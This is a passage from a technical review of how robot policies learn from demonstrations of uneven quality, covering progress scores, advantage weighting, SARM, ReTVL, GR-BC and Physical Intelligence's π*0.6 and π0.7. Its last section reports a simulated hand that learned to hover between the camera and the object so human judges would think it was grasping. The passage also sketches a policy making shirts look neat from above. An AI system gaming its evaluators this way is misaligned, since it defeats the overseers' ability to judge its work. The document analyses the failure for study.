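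In two levels, participants knew the value of each gem but not where the gems were, so the best strategy was to follow an agent. In both, 87.5% took a path closer to that of the agent who shared their values. When all the gems were new and participants hadn't been told what the gems were worth, 69% and then 76% followed that agent. Another group had to choose between two unfamiliar agents after seeing how these agents' choices compared with those of the original pair. In the first level, 66% followed the agent who shared their values. In the second, only 53% did, which is no better than chance, possibly because some wanted to find out what the other gem was worth.

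The experiment has some weaknesses. In their written explanations, 53 people mentioned choosing at random. Participants may also have thought one agent was more skilled, although the instructions said the agents were equally capable.

Taylor-Davies and colleagues point out that imitation learning for robots usually assumes a single demonstrator. In a shared collection of recordings, one person may fold shirts into squares while another rolls them up. A progress score can't determine which of them to copy, because someone has to choose the goal before progress can be measured.

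### Which states to aim for

A demonstrator with the right goal may still do things the robot can't, such as reaching across a table too wide for its arm. *To Follow or not to Follow* (Lee, Hu and colleagues, 2019) introduces SILO for such cases. SILO learns from demonstrations that contain observations but no actions.

SILO has two policies. One picks a frame from the next five in the demonstration, and the other moves the robot until the object is within about 2 centimetres of its position in that frame. The frame-picking policy gets a reward of 1 for each picked frame the robot reaches. If the robot fails to reach a frame, the attempt ends, so picking an unreachable frame loses all later rewards. A small discount for each skipped frame discourages unnecessary skipping.

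The table shows how often the robot reached the end of a demonstration it had not trained on.

| Task | Every frame in order | Random skipping | SILO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block around a new obstacle | 0% | 13% | 70% |
| Pick and place with a shorter reach | 0% | 23% | 95% |
| Align two pieces of furniture | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| Push a block around a new obstacle, real arm | – | 10% | 25% |

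Following every frame in order was bound to fail because every demonstration contained states the robot couldn't reach. It also taught the robot to press down on the block so that it popped up. The second frame of the pick-and-place demonstrations showed the block slightly above the table, and the robot could match that frame this way without grasping the block.

The real arm trained for only 12 hours. SILO also avoided most of the difficulty of working from images, because the block's position came from the simulator or from a printed marker. When a network estimated the position from simulated images instead, pick-and-place worked about as well, but pushing the block around the obstacle did not work as well.

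SILO accounts for whether the robot can reach a state, but not whether reaching it is useful. If a demonstrator fumbles in a way the robot can reproduce, the frame-picking policy is rewarded for following the fumble.

### How a reward becomes a set of weights

Leaving out the fumble requires a measure of how good each recorded action was. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) derives weights for the recorded actions from reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from a reference policy.

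Let μ(a | o) be the reference policy, which here describes how the demonstrators behaved, and let A(o, a) be the advantage of an action over that behaviour. For each observation o, the new policy π should maximise

Σ π(a | o) A(o, a) − β Σ π(a | o) log [π(a | o) / μ(a | o)],

where both sums run over the possible actions. The first sum is the average advantage. The second is zero if π equals μ and grows as the two policies diverge, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

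The probabilities must add up to 1, so raising one means lowering another. At the maximum, no such exchange can bring an improvement, which requires A(o, a) − β log [π(a | o) / μ(a | o)] to be the same for every action. Solving for π gives

π(a | o) = μ(a | o) exp(A(o, a)/β) / Z(o),

where Z(o) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the demonstrators of the drawer task gripped the middle handle in 60% of recordings and the upper handle in 40%. With the values of 0.8 and 0.1 used earlier, the average value is 0.52, so the advantages are 0.28 and −0.42. If β is 0.35, the exponential factors are 2.23 and 0.30, and the new policy grips the middle handle 92% of the time. A stronger penalty, with β at 0.7, raises the share to only 80%. An action that no demonstrator took keeps a probability of zero.

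A network can't store this ideal policy for every possible image, so training has to fit the network to it. The recorded actions are already samples from μ, which means that the fit only needs the exponential factor as a weight:

loss = −average over the recordings of exp(A(o, a)/β) · log π(a | o).

If every weight is 1, this is plain behaviour cloning. Leaving Z(o) out of the loss changes how much each situation counts but not which actions the loss favours there. The loss also uses the situations in the recordings rather than those the new policy will encounter, which is a good approximation only while the new policy behaves similarly to the policy that produced the recordings. Because the exponential can become very large, Peng and colleagues cap the weights.

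An older method used the total later reward as the exponent, without subtracting the value of the situation. Subtracting it made a large difference in experiments with simulated bodies. Otherwise, a clumsy movement shortly before success can get more weight than an excellent one at the start, because the reward is closer.

A progress score can stand in for the value function. If the agent receives no reward during a short stretch of actions, the advantage of that stretch is roughly the progress score at its end minus the score at its start.

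### Giving every flattened shirt the same score

When labels are based on elapsed time, a fully flattened shirt could be labeled anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues had people watch the recordings and mark where each subtask began and ended. They used five subtasks for 500 recordings and eight for another 200. Annotators also marked serious mistakes, such as an arm hitting the table hard, and the researchers excluded those recordings from the reward model's training.

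The share of a subtask, α_k, is the average fraction of a recording that it takes up. If a frame is a fraction τ of the way through subtask k, its progress label is

y = α_1 + … + α_(k−1) + α_k τ.

With three subtasks whose shares are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, a frame halfway through the second is labeled 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35. In the actual five-subtask version, flattening took up 25% of a recording on average and folding 55%. Every recording now has the same label when flattening ends, but within a subtask the label still follows elapsed time.

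SARM learns to predict these labels with two small networks. Their input is the first image of the recording, eight later images taken a second apart, and the positions of the robot's joints. One network estimates which subtask the robot is working on. The other uses that estimate to predict τ, and the formula above combines the two outputs. Both networks also train on partly reversed recordings, as in *ReWiND*.

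The researchers tested the scores on 36 attempts by a real robot, of which 12 succeeded, 12 partly succeeded and 12 failed. An attempt counted as a predicted success if its final score was above 0.8 and its average over the last third was above 0.6. The table shows how many attempts of each kind each model classified correctly. LIV and VLC are earlier reward models that compare images with a written instruction.

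| Reward model | Successes | Partial successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARM | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| SARM without reversed frames | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| ReWiND | 12 | 8 | 7 |
| LIV | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| GVL | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| VLC | 12 | 0 | 0 |

In one failed attempt, the robot had nearly finished folding when it crumpled the shirt, then put it, unfolded, in the corner where finished shirts belong. ReWiND gave the final state a high score, while SARM's score reflected the setback. SARM's lead was smaller on a second task, unloading dishes from a rack, where it classified 30 of 36 attempts correctly and ReWiND classified 28 correctly.

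### Weighting the demonstrations

SARM scores each recording at the start and end of a short stretch of actions, and r is the change in progress. The system keeps a running mean m and standard deviation s of these changes, and uses them to place r on a ramp:

ramp = (r − (m − 2s)) / 4s, limited to the range 0 to 1.

A stretch gets a weight of 1 if r is above a threshold and 0 if r is negative. If r is between 0 and the threshold, the weight is the ramp value. With a mean of 0.02, a standard deviation of 0.02 and a threshold of 0.04, the ramp runs from −0.02 to 0.06.

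| Change in progress | Ramp value | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| −0.01 | 0.125 | 0 |
| −0.03 | 0 | 0 |

Data that shows no progress thus gets a quarter of the full weight, and data that shows any loss of progress gets zero. The exponential formula never gives a weight of exactly 0, so SARM's rule uses the same idea but is not the exact solution derived above.

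The rule also compares every stretch with the same overall mean, whereas an advantage compares an action with what usually happens in that situation. SARM reduces this problem by giving each subtask a share of progress proportional to its typical duration. If a typical recording lasts 100 seconds and the subtasks take 10, 50 and 40 seconds, each second of normal work adds about 0.01 in all three. If each subtask instead had a share of one third, each second would add 0.033 in the 10-second subtask but only 0.007 in the 50-second one, so a common threshold would strongly favour the shorter subtask.

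In the folding experiments, a stretch was 25 actions long, or 0.83 seconds, and the threshold was 0.01. A stretch got full weight if it was fast enough to finish the shirt in about 83 seconds at that pace, which only about the fastest 5% of demonstrations managed. The rule mainly rewards speed and doesn't distinguish careful movements from hesitant ones.

### The folding results

The researchers trained four policies, all starting from π0, a publicly available robot policy. One copied all 200 hours equally. Another copied only the 20 hours of recordings in which the demonstrator finished within two minutes. The other two applied SARM's weighting rule to all 200 hours, one using progress scores from SARM and the other using scores from ReWiND. Each rate comes from 12 trials, four with each of three shirts.

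| Training | Move a shirt from box to table | Fold a flat shirt | Flatten and fold a crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All recordings, plain cloning | 100% | 8% | 0% |
| Recordings under two minutes, plain cloning | 100% | 58% | 0% |
| All recordings, weighted with ReWiND | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| All recordings, weighted with SARM | 100% | 83% | 67% |

With 12 trials, the gap between 83% and 58% could be luck, but the gap between 67% and 0% is too large for that. The best policy succeeded in all four trials with a crumpled blue shirt, but in only two of four with the red one and the same with the black one.

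Discarding slow recordings helped a lot with flat shirts but not at all with crumpled ones. Chen and colleagues explain that duration alone does not identify the demonstrations that show difficult decisions, such as judging whether a shirt is flat enough to fold. A two-minute limit may also keep mostly recordings in which the shirt happened to be easy to flatten.

The two weighted policies differed only in their progress scores. Replacing SARM's scores with the less accurate ones from ReWiND cut the success rate from 83% to 50% and from 67% to 25%. Weighting with ReWiND's scores still worked better than not weighting at all.

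### Other ways to set the weights

Later systems set or apply the weights differently. Cao and colleagues use three levels of weight for Grana, with separate thresholds for human and robot actions. *WARP-RM* (2026) estimates the speed of progress and uses it either to weight stretches or to remove the slow ones before training. *Learning to Fold* (2026), which describes a prizewinning entry in a garment-folding competition, uses exp(A/β) to set how often training loads each frame. On average, this has the same effect as weighting the loss, but it uses little computing time on frames with low weights.

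TOPReward, developed by Chen and colleagues, scores a video by the probability a vision-language model gives to the answer "True", and it needs no marked recordings. They set the weight to exp(0.2 × change in reward), with a maximum of 2. A rise of 2.5 in the reward gives a weight of 1.65, and a fall of 2.5 still gives 0.61. They trained policies on 50 demonstrations for each of six tasks with a small real arm. Each score below is the sum, over 10 trials, of the fraction of subtasks completed, so it is not a success rate.

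| Task | Plain cloning | Weighted with TOPReward |
|---|---|---|
| Place a toy car in a box | 2 | 3 |
| Stack two cubes | 1 | 2.33 |
| Put a pen into a cup | 5.67 | 6.33 |
| Place a doll in a box | 7 | 10 |
| Pick up a cube | 7 | 10 |
| Put a cube in a cup | 6 | 9 |

Some of these gains are small, but all six favour weighting. If weighting made no difference, that would happen about once in 64 experiments.

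### Learning from retries

When a demonstrator misses a grasp and tries again, the situation just before the second try must have been worse than it was before the mistake or after the recovery. Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026) build a value function, ReTVL, on this observation in *Beyond Monotonic Progress*. Annotators mark only the start of the correction in each retry. This took them less than a minute per recording on average, and their marks differed by only 0.19 seconds.

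Away from the retries, ReTVL learns from elapsed time. Near a retry, it learns from pairs of moments within about 2.4 seconds of the mark. Values should fall as the mark approaches and rise after it, so in each pair the moment further from the mark should have the higher value V. The loss for a pair is

−w log σ((V(further) − V(nearer))/T),

where σ is the logistic function and T sets how sharply the loss reacts to the difference. The weight w shrinks with distance from the mark, since it is often unclear when a mistake began or a recovery ended.

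On new recordings, the average value during the second before the mark was higher than the value at the mark in 74% of retries. The figure was 33% for TOPReward and 9% for Robometer, although Robometer was the best at ordering the frames of clean successes.

Qin and colleagues also tried adding a dip to the progress labels around each mark, which reduced the 74% to 49%. Grana's labels also contain such dips, but there they improved predictions. The difference may be that Grana's annotators marked the whole interval in which things went wrong.

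The researchers then used SARM's weighting rule to train policies for four real tasks. For comparison, they trained a second value function on the time remaining until success, as Amin and colleagues do. Each rate comes from 20 trials.

| Task | Plain cloning | Weighted by time remaining | Weighted with ReTVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a spoon | 60% | 65% | 85% |
| Stack three blocks | 45% | 80% | 95% |
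| Fold a towel | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Put an object in a drawer | 10% | 40% | 60% |

### Counting the remaining steps with a graph

In *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) calculate progress without training a reward model. Their method, GR-BC, samples a state every half second from each recording and links it to the next one in that recording. It also links states from different recordings if they look alike from all three cameras and the gripper is open in both or closed in both. A shortest-path search backwards from the successful endings then finds the fewest steps from each state to success.

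This makes it possible to learn from parts of failed attempts. Suppose a robot realigns a graphics card with its slot and then drops the card. If the realigned state resembles one in a successful recording, the graph has a route from there to success, and the realignment counts as progress even though the attempt failed.

A one-second stretch gets a weight between 1 and 1.5 if it makes progress, and 0 if it makes almost none or if progress dips too far along the way. For example, if the scale covers 900 steps, a stretch that brings success 30 steps closer raises progress by 0.033 and gets a weight of 1.29.

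The robot practised in rounds, with a person taking over when needed, and each round's recordings were added to the graph. In the graphics card task, success started at 0%. After two rounds, it reached 67% with GR-BC and 17% when the policy copied all the data equally. After three rounds, the figures were 92% and 63%. GR-BC also had the best final result on the other three tasks, which were inserting a memory stick, fitting a part into a socket and tightening two screws.

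It also beat a version of SARM, but that result is weak evidence about SARM itself, because Li and colleagues avoided marking subtasks by treating each recording as a single stage. This brings back the elapsed-time labels that SARM was designed to replace.

The graph can link two states that look alike but are far apart in the task. Without the check on the gripper, 16% of the links between recordings joined an open gripper to a closed one. The two screws caused a similar problem, so for that task the researchers added earlier frames to the description of each state.

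### When weighting discards a correction

Suppose a robot has gripped a shirt by the sleeve instead of the hem. The demonstrator opens the gripper, backs away and takes hold of the hem. The progress score might fall from 0.42 to 0.39 during the retreat and then rise to 0.44. With the settings in the example above, SARM's rule gives the retreat a weight of 0 and the new grip a weight of 1. The policy learns to grip the hem but not to let go of the sleeve, so it may get stuck after making the same mistake.

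A less sensitive score can make the opposite error. If it keeps rising with time even during the mistake, the mistake gets a positive weight and the policy learns to make it. Qin and colleagues checked for both errors by applying SARM's rule to the scores of four models.

| Source of the scores | Average weight of corrections | Stretches of successful recordings given weight 0 | Harmful stretches kept |
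|---|---|---|---|
| TOPReward | 0.50 | 33% | 70% |
| Robometer | 0.43 | 9% | 90% |
| Time remaining | 0.44 | 15% | 74% |
| ReTVL | 0.64 | 15% | 21% |

Robometer discarded the least from successful recordings but kept nearly all the harmful stretches. It also gave successful recordings an average weight of 0.85 and corrections about half that. ReTVL gave corrections more weight, probably because its annotators mark the moment when the correction starts. The value is lowest at that moment, so moving away from the sleeve already counts as an improvement.

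Counting the remaining steps can have the same effect. If the shortest recorded route from the wrong grip to a folded shirt begins with letting go, letting go leaves fewer steps to success. This depends on the links between recordings, because without them a failed attempt has no route to success. In one task, GR-BC gave 62% of all stretches a weight of 0 without the links, compared with 25% with them.

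TOPReward's own formula always gives weights above zero, so it keeps every correction but also gives some weight to every mistake. Amin and colleagues avoid this trade-off by keeping all the data and labelling its quality.

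## Combining pictures, human ratings and imitation: π*0.6 and π0.7

Physical Intelligence, a company that builds general-purpose models for controlling robots, released π\*0.6 in November 2025 and π0.7 in April 2026. In both models, the policy receives an extra input indicating how good each recording was, so it can train on recordings that a weighting rule like SARM's would discard. For π\*0.6, that input is computed using a value function trained on people's success labels. For π0.7, people rate the recordings directly, and an image generator adds pictures of the state to reach next.

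π\*0.6 and π0.7 are both *vision-language-action models*. A vision-language model forms the core of the policy, and a smaller network, the action expert, produces the movements. π\*0.6 receives images from three cameras and a written instruction, and controls two arms at 50 steps per second.

### From one success label to thousands of action labels

Amin and colleagues call their training method Recap. The model first trains on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots, and then on demonstrations of a single task. After that, a loop of three steps runs one or more times:

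1. The robot attempts the task, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure. During some attempts, an operator watches and takes over by remote control when the robot makes a mistake.
2. A value function trains on all the data for the task so far, including the original demonstrations.
3. The policy trains on the same data, with a label on each action that says whether its advantage was high enough.

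Each round starts again from the pretrained general model, which keeps the policy and the value function from drifting over several rounds.

The success label determines the reward for the last step of an attempt, which is 0 for a success and a large penalty for a failure. Every other step earns −1. In a successful attempt, the total future reward is therefore minus the number of steps left. The value function learns to predict this total from the images and the instruction.

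Suppose the robot is making espresso and the value function predicts 3,000 more steps, or one minute. To judge an action, the system looks 50 steps ahead. If the prediction has fallen to 2,900, the advantage is −50 − 2,900 + 3,000 = 50, because the robot made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps. If the robot didn't move, the prediction stays at 3,000 and the advantage is −50. If it picked up the portafilter (the handled basket that holds the ground coffee) at a bad angle, the prediction might rise to 4,500, which gives an advantage of −1,550.

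If the robot grasps the portafilter badly, it may not fail until it tries to lock the portafilter into the machine. Amin and colleagues use this example on the company's website to explain why the system needs a value function, since the mistake was in the grasp and not in the insertion. The method works only if the value function can recognise a bad grasp in the images, which it can learn only from attempts in which such grasps caused problems.

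The policy receives the label as text, either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". The researchers set a threshold for each task so that about 40% of the data from the robot's own attempts counts as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, the demonstrations had produced a reliable but slow policy, so the researchers raised the threshold until only about 10% counted as positive, which made the label mainly an indicator of speed.

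π*0.6 labels every action an operator takes during a correction as positive. The policy therefore learns to repeat actions such as letting go of a shirt after a wrong grip, which SARM's rule can give a weight of 0. This labeling assumes that experts always correct well, though the π*0.6 paper notes that taking over disrupts an attempt and that the quality of corrections varies.

### What the label does to the policy

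Let I stand for the positive label and π_ref for the mixture of human and robot behaviour in the data. Bayes' rule gives

π_ref(a | I, o) = π_ref(a | o) · p(I | a, o) / p(I | o).

If the operator sets the label to positive, the policy chooses actions in proportion to how often they received that label. Suppose the gripper took the middle handle in 60 of 100 recordings of the drawer task and the upper handle in the other 40. The value function is imperfect, so 45 of the 60 middle grips and 5 of the 40 upper grips are labelled positive. With the label set to positive, the policy then takes the middle handle in 45 of 50 cases, or 90%.

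Training omits the label 30% of the time, so the same network also learns the unlabelled behaviour π_ref(a | o). The researchers can then exaggerate the difference between the two with an exponent β:

π̂(a | o) ∝ π_ref(a | o) · [π_ref(a | I, o) / π_ref(a | o)]^β.

With β = 1, this is the labelled policy. With β = 2, the middle handle gets a weight of 0.6 × 1.5² = 1.35 and the upper one 0.4 × 0.25² = 0.025, so the robot takes the middle handle 98% of the time. Large values of β push movements to the edge of what the policy has learned and can make them too aggressive. Amin and colleagues therefore rely mostly on the threshold and use moderate values of β where they help.

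In theory, the resulting policy is at least as good as the behaviour in the data if the advantages are correct. The same is true of the exponential weights used in selective imitation, but those weights grow with the advantage, while the label only records whether the advantage passed the threshold.

One of the researchers' two main reasons for labelling data instead of discarding it was that large models generalise best when trained on a lot of data. The network presumably still learns something about how cloth moves from a fumbled grasp, and the negative label keeps the fumble out of the behaviour the operator asks for.

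The other reason is that standard reinforcement learning algorithms require the probability the policy assigned to an action. The action expert produces a movement by gradually refining random noise, and no simple formula gives that probability for such a network. Training with a label avoids the problem because it uses the ordinary imitation loss.

### Laundry, espresso and boxes

Amin and colleagues measured success rate and throughput, the number of successes per hour. Human raters judged each attempt on several aspects of quality, and the researchers combined these judgments into one success label. The table shows changes relative to the policy before it practised on the task.

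| Task | Time limit | Practice data | Change after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | 200 seconds | 2 rounds of 300 attempts, no corrections | Throughput up by 50% |
| Fold a button-up shirt | 500 seconds | 450 attempts, plus 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
| Make a double espresso | 200 seconds | 414 attempts, plus 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
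| Assemble, label and stack a box | 600 seconds | 2 rounds of 600 attempts, plus 360 with corrections | Throughput doubled |

Final success rates were above 90% on every task except the button-up shirt, one of the hardest of the 11 kinds of laundry the policy had trained on. In box assembly, throughput fell after the first round and doubled only after the second. Most of the remaining failures happened because the robot ran out of time.

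If failures at making espresso halved and ended below 10%, the robot must have succeeded roughly 80% of the time before it practised. That is hard to reconcile with the company's website, where the researchers say that espresso success more than doubled, which would put the earlier rate below 50%.

The robots also worked outside these tests. One made espresso for 13 hours, another folded 50 unfamiliar items in an unfamiliar home, and a third assembled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory. These runs show that the policies can work for long periods, but no failure counts are given.

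The researchers compared their method with two other ways to use the same data on the T-shirt and shorts task. One was *advantage-weighted regression*, the exponential weighting developed by Peng and colleagues. The other was a version of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. Neither improved much on the policy the robot had before practice. With advantage-weighted regression, the robot had a reasonable success rate but moved slowly. PPO was stable only with a limit so tight that the policy learned little.

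This result supports labelling, but it covers only one task. The alternatives also started from a pretrained model that had never trained with advantage labels, which may explain part of the gap. Weighting also helped a great deal with SARM's mixed-quality demonstrations.

In a further experiment, the robot had to fold an orange T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier policy often left it facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time. According to the main text, this improvement came from the robot's own attempts alone, but an appendix lists more than 600 episodes with human corrections for the same experiment, so it is unclear whether success labels alone were enough to correct the fault.

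### The prompt of π0.7

Recap produces a separate specialist for each task. With π0.7, Ai and colleagues wanted a single model that performs all these tasks and handles unfamiliar ones. They expanded the policy's input, or prompt, to describe how to do the task as well as what to do.

| Part of the prompt | Example | Source during training | Source when the robot runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Peel vegetables | Written label | User |
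| Subtask | Pick up the peeler | Written label for each segment | A second model, or a person giving instructions |
| Subgoal images | Front camera and two wrist cameras | Later frames of the recording, or generated images | Image generator |
| Speed | 8,000 steps | Length of the recording, to the nearest 500 steps | A length that only 15% of the task's recordings beat |
| Quality | 5 | Human rating from 1 to 5 | Always 5 |
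| Mistake | False | Human marks on segments | Always false |
| Control mode | Joint | Type of command recorded | Operator's choice |

In a subgoal's three views, the front camera mostly shows where the objects should end up, while the wrist cameras show how the gripper should hold them. Training randomly leaves out parts of the prompt, so the policy also works when some are missing.

The training data for π0.7 include failures, clumsy demonstrations, videos of people and attempts by earlier models. The earlier models include π\*0.6, whose attempts during its own training let π0.7 learn the specialists' skills by imitation.

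### Pictures from a generator

The image generator is BAGEL, an existing 14-billion-parameter model trained on pictures from the web to create and edit images. This approach follows SuSIE, a 2023 system that also used a pretrained image-editing model to generate subgoals for robots. BAGEL can already generate pictures of an open microwave or a bowl of fruit, even if no robot recording shows one.

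Ai and colleagues trained the generator further on segments of robot recordings and of videos that people filmed from their own viewpoint, with the last images of each segment as the target. The labels had to be accurate, especially in the timing of the segments. If a segment labelled "pick up the peeler" ends two seconds late, the generator may learn to show the peeler already touching the carrot.

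While the robot runs, the generator makes new images whenever the subtask changes, or after four seconds. Generating them takes 1.25 seconds on four powerful graphics cards, and the robot keeps moving toward the old subgoal in the meantime.

The policy also has to learn how to use such images. A real later frame in the prompt makes the recorded movement much easier to predict, because the policy only has to work out how to get from one picture to the other. So that it also learned to act without this help, the researchers put subgoal images in only 25% of the training examples. A quarter of the real images came from the end of the segment, and the rest from a random moment in the next four seconds.

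Generated images differ from real frames, so a policy trained only on real frames would receive unfamiliar pictures at run time. The researchers therefore generated many subgoal images in advance and added training examples that used them in place of the real frames. The recorded movements in these examples don't lead exactly to what the picture shows, so the policy probably learns to treat the picture as a guide that may be slightly off.

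### Asking for a 5

π0.7 uses human ratings as labels, not as a reward, so no part of its training optimizes for higher ratings. The policy only learns which movements accompanied each rating.

When ratings are used as labels, a policy reproduces wrongly rated behaviour roughly in proportion to how common it is in the data. Suppose raters give a 5 to 310 folding recordings, but in 10 of them the shirt only looks neat from above and has a sleeve bunched up underneath. A policy asked for a 5 would then bunch the sleeve about 3% of the time. A policy trained to maximise a reward model fitted to the same ratings could learn to bunch the sleeve every time, if that were easier and scored just as well.

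The drawback is that asking for a 5 can't produce anything much better than the best recorded behaviour. Ratings also depend partly on luck, since an attempt that starts with an almost flat shirt is more likely to earn a 5. If attempts with crumpled shirts seldom earned a 5, the robot has few examples to follow when asked for a 5 on a crumpled shirt. The labels of π\*0.6 largely avoid this problem because an advantage already takes the situation into account. Marking mistakes by segment helps π0.7 in a similar way, since a recording with one fumble can keep its 5 while the fumble is labelled separately.

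Reward still affects π0.7 indirectly. Its training data includes attempts by π\*0.6, which was trained with a value function. If π\*0.6 learned a bad habit from errors in that value function, π0.7 could learn it from those attempts, unless the raters noticed it.

### What the ratings and pictures contribute

On the laundry, espresso and box tasks, π0.7 had success rates similar to those of the π\*0.6 specialists, and higher throughput on button-up shirts and boxes. Ai and colleagues then trained one version without the information on speed, quality and mistakes, and another without any recordings of robots acting on their own. Both did worse than the full model on all four tasks, especially in throughput. The second version's training data excluded the specialists' skilled attempts as well as the failures, so this comparison does not show that the failures were useful.

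A separate experiment tested more directly whether to label poor data or discard it. The researchers ranked human demonstrations of folding T-shirts and shorts by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% and all of them, each with and without the extra information. Adding worse demonstrations kept improving the models trained with the extra information, but could make the others worse.

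The subgoal images made little difference on short new tasks such as wiping headphones or spinning a desk fan. They helped more with unusual instructions, such as picking up the object one would use to eat soup, and when a robot had to do a task that only other robots had done in the data.

Folding shirts with two large industrial arms was the hardest such case. All the folding recordings came from smaller robots, which often grip cloth at a slant, but the large arms do better with a vertical grip. With generated subgoals, π0.7 succeeded in 80% of its attempts. Ten expert operators who had folded shirts with the small robot, but never with the large one, had three attempts each without practice and succeeded in 80.6% of them.

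People can also replace the model that chooses subtasks. Ai and colleagues report on the company's website that when a user asked the robot only to put a sweet potato into an air fryer, it completed part of the task after a few false starts. It did much better when a person gave it one instruction at a time. The researchers trained the model that chooses subtasks on these instructions, and the robot then did about as well on its own, with no new demonstrations.

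Two tests required the robot to do the opposite of what its training data showed. In every recording of clearing a table, rubbish goes into the rubbish bin and dishes go into a tub. In the first test, the robot had to put seven dishes or utensils in the rubbish bin and five pieces of rubbish in the tub. In the second, it had to move food from the microwave to the fridge, although the recordings only showed the opposite direction. Earlier models struggled with both tests. π0.7 did much better, but it depended on the subgoal images for the microwave task.

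### Policies that barely need the instruction

A robot told to carry food to the fridge may carry it to the microwave instead. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traces this problem to how people collect data. An operator usually repeats one task in one scene, so the picture alone reveals the task. If every recording with a cabinet has the instruction "open the middle drawer", the policy can learn to open that drawer without using the instruction.

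This puts a limit on what the policy can learn from language. For an instruction ℓ, an action a and an observation o,

I(ℓ; a | o) ≤ H(ℓ | o).

The left side is the information that instruction and action share once the picture is known, and the right side is the uncertainty about the instruction given the picture. The right side is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, if the same cabinet appears equally often with instructions for each of its three drawers, and zero if it always appears with the same instruction.

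To see how much this matters, Lian and colleagues trained policies that never received an instruction and tested them on two simulated benchmarks, RoboCasa and LIBERO.

| Test | With instructions | Without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 47.8% | 44.6% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

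LIBERO Goal is the only test in which the same scene goes with several tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer or on a stove. A high score on the other tests is therefore almost no evidence of whether a policy follows instructions. But the ordinary policy that scored 97.4% on LIBERO Goal must have used its instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary policies ignore them.

*JEPA-WAM* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from tests on a real robot. The 11 tasks share a table and many of the same objects, so the picture alone doesn't show whether the robot should hand over the egg or put it on a plate. An earlier Physical Intelligence model, π0, often confused handing over with putting down, even after training on 1,370 demonstrations of these tasks. The demonstrations included more examples of putting down, which may have made it the default action.

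Lian and colleagues address this by adding a training term that rewards the network when the instruction is easier to predict from the picture and the network's representation of the action together than from the picture alone. On SimplerEnv, a simulated test that looks different from the training data, this raised average success from 55.2% to 66.5%.

The problem may be worst when users adapt a large model to a single job, because their recordings tend to show one task in one place. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* announced a service that lets outside developers adapt the company's latest models by uploading their own data.

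### When the goal picture is a guess

Subgoal images make an instruction harder to ignore because they show the intended result, such as the food in the fridge. But they can also introduce errors, because π0.7 uses a model to generate them from the instruction. V-JEPA 2-AC instead plans toward photographs supplied by a person. If π0.7 is told to open "the middle drawer" and the image generator shows a different drawer open, the robot receives a clear image of the wrong drawer.

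Ai and colleagues do not report how often the generator shows the wrong object or a state the robot cannot reach. The tests with and without subgoals compare averages, which could improve even if some pictures were badly wrong.

*JEPA-WAM* provides some evidence on pictures that the robot can't reproduce. Its generator receives only the instruction, not an image of the robot's surroundings, so its pictures show a different table with the objects in different places. An encoder from the V-JEPA family turns each picture into features, which the policy receives along with the instruction. Each success rate in the results table is based on 110 trials. Fast-WAM is the same policy without the pictures.

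| Condition | π0 | Fast-WAM | JEPA-WAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar scenes and instructions | 30.0% | 77.3% | 87.3% |
| Scenes with new distracting objects | 7.3% | 47.3% | 74.5% |
| New wording | 23.6% | 66.4% | 80.9% |

Liu and colleagues also replaced the generated pictures with frames from successful demonstrations, which show the right robot at the right table. They compared the two on eight of the tasks, with 64 pictures per instruction, and the generated pictures did better in all three conditions. With distracting objects, the robot succeeded in 61.2% of trials with generated pictures and 47.5% with real frames. The other two gaps were 5 percentage points, which could be chance with 80 trials per condition. The researchers suggest that generated pictures work better because they show the important objects more prominently and vary more in their backgrounds.

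A picture can therefore be useful even if the robot can't reach the state it shows, provided the policy has learned to take from it only which objects matter and how they should relate. π0.7 uses its pictures more literally, since they start from the robot's current view and show where the gripper should be a few seconds later. This precision helps with folding a shirt, but it probably makes a wrong picture more harmful.

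Neither group gave a robot a picture that contradicted its instruction, but π0.7's training offers some clues about what might happen. In 30% of the training examples with subgoal images, the policy received no subtask text, so it learned to act on the picture without it. When it received both, they normally agreed, so it had little chance to learn which to follow. A new picture after four seconds might correct the error. But if the gripper is already on the upper handle by then, the new picture will be generated from a scene in which opening the upper drawer looks like the natural next step.

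An operator could spot this kind of misunderstanding before the robot acts on it, because the subgoal is an ordinary picture. But π0.7 uses a new set of subgoal images every few seconds, so checking them all would be less practical than checking a single picture of the final state.

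## When the camera hides the failure: the simulated grasping hand

An operator who checks a subgoal picture, or a judge who watches a clip, can catch only the mistakes visible in it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned only to look as if it were grasping them.

Evaluators compared short clips of the robot's attempts, as they did for the Atari agents in the same project. The robot placed its hand between the camera and the object. On a flat screen, this looked much like a real grasp, although the hand was only in front of the object.

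The robot could learn this without any notion of an evaluator. Early in training, most clips probably showed the hand nowhere near the object, so evaluators preferred clips with the hand over it as better attempts, and training made that behavior more common. Hovering is also easier than grasping. The hand can be anywhere along the line from the camera to the object, while a grasp works at only one depth and requires the fingers to close properly.

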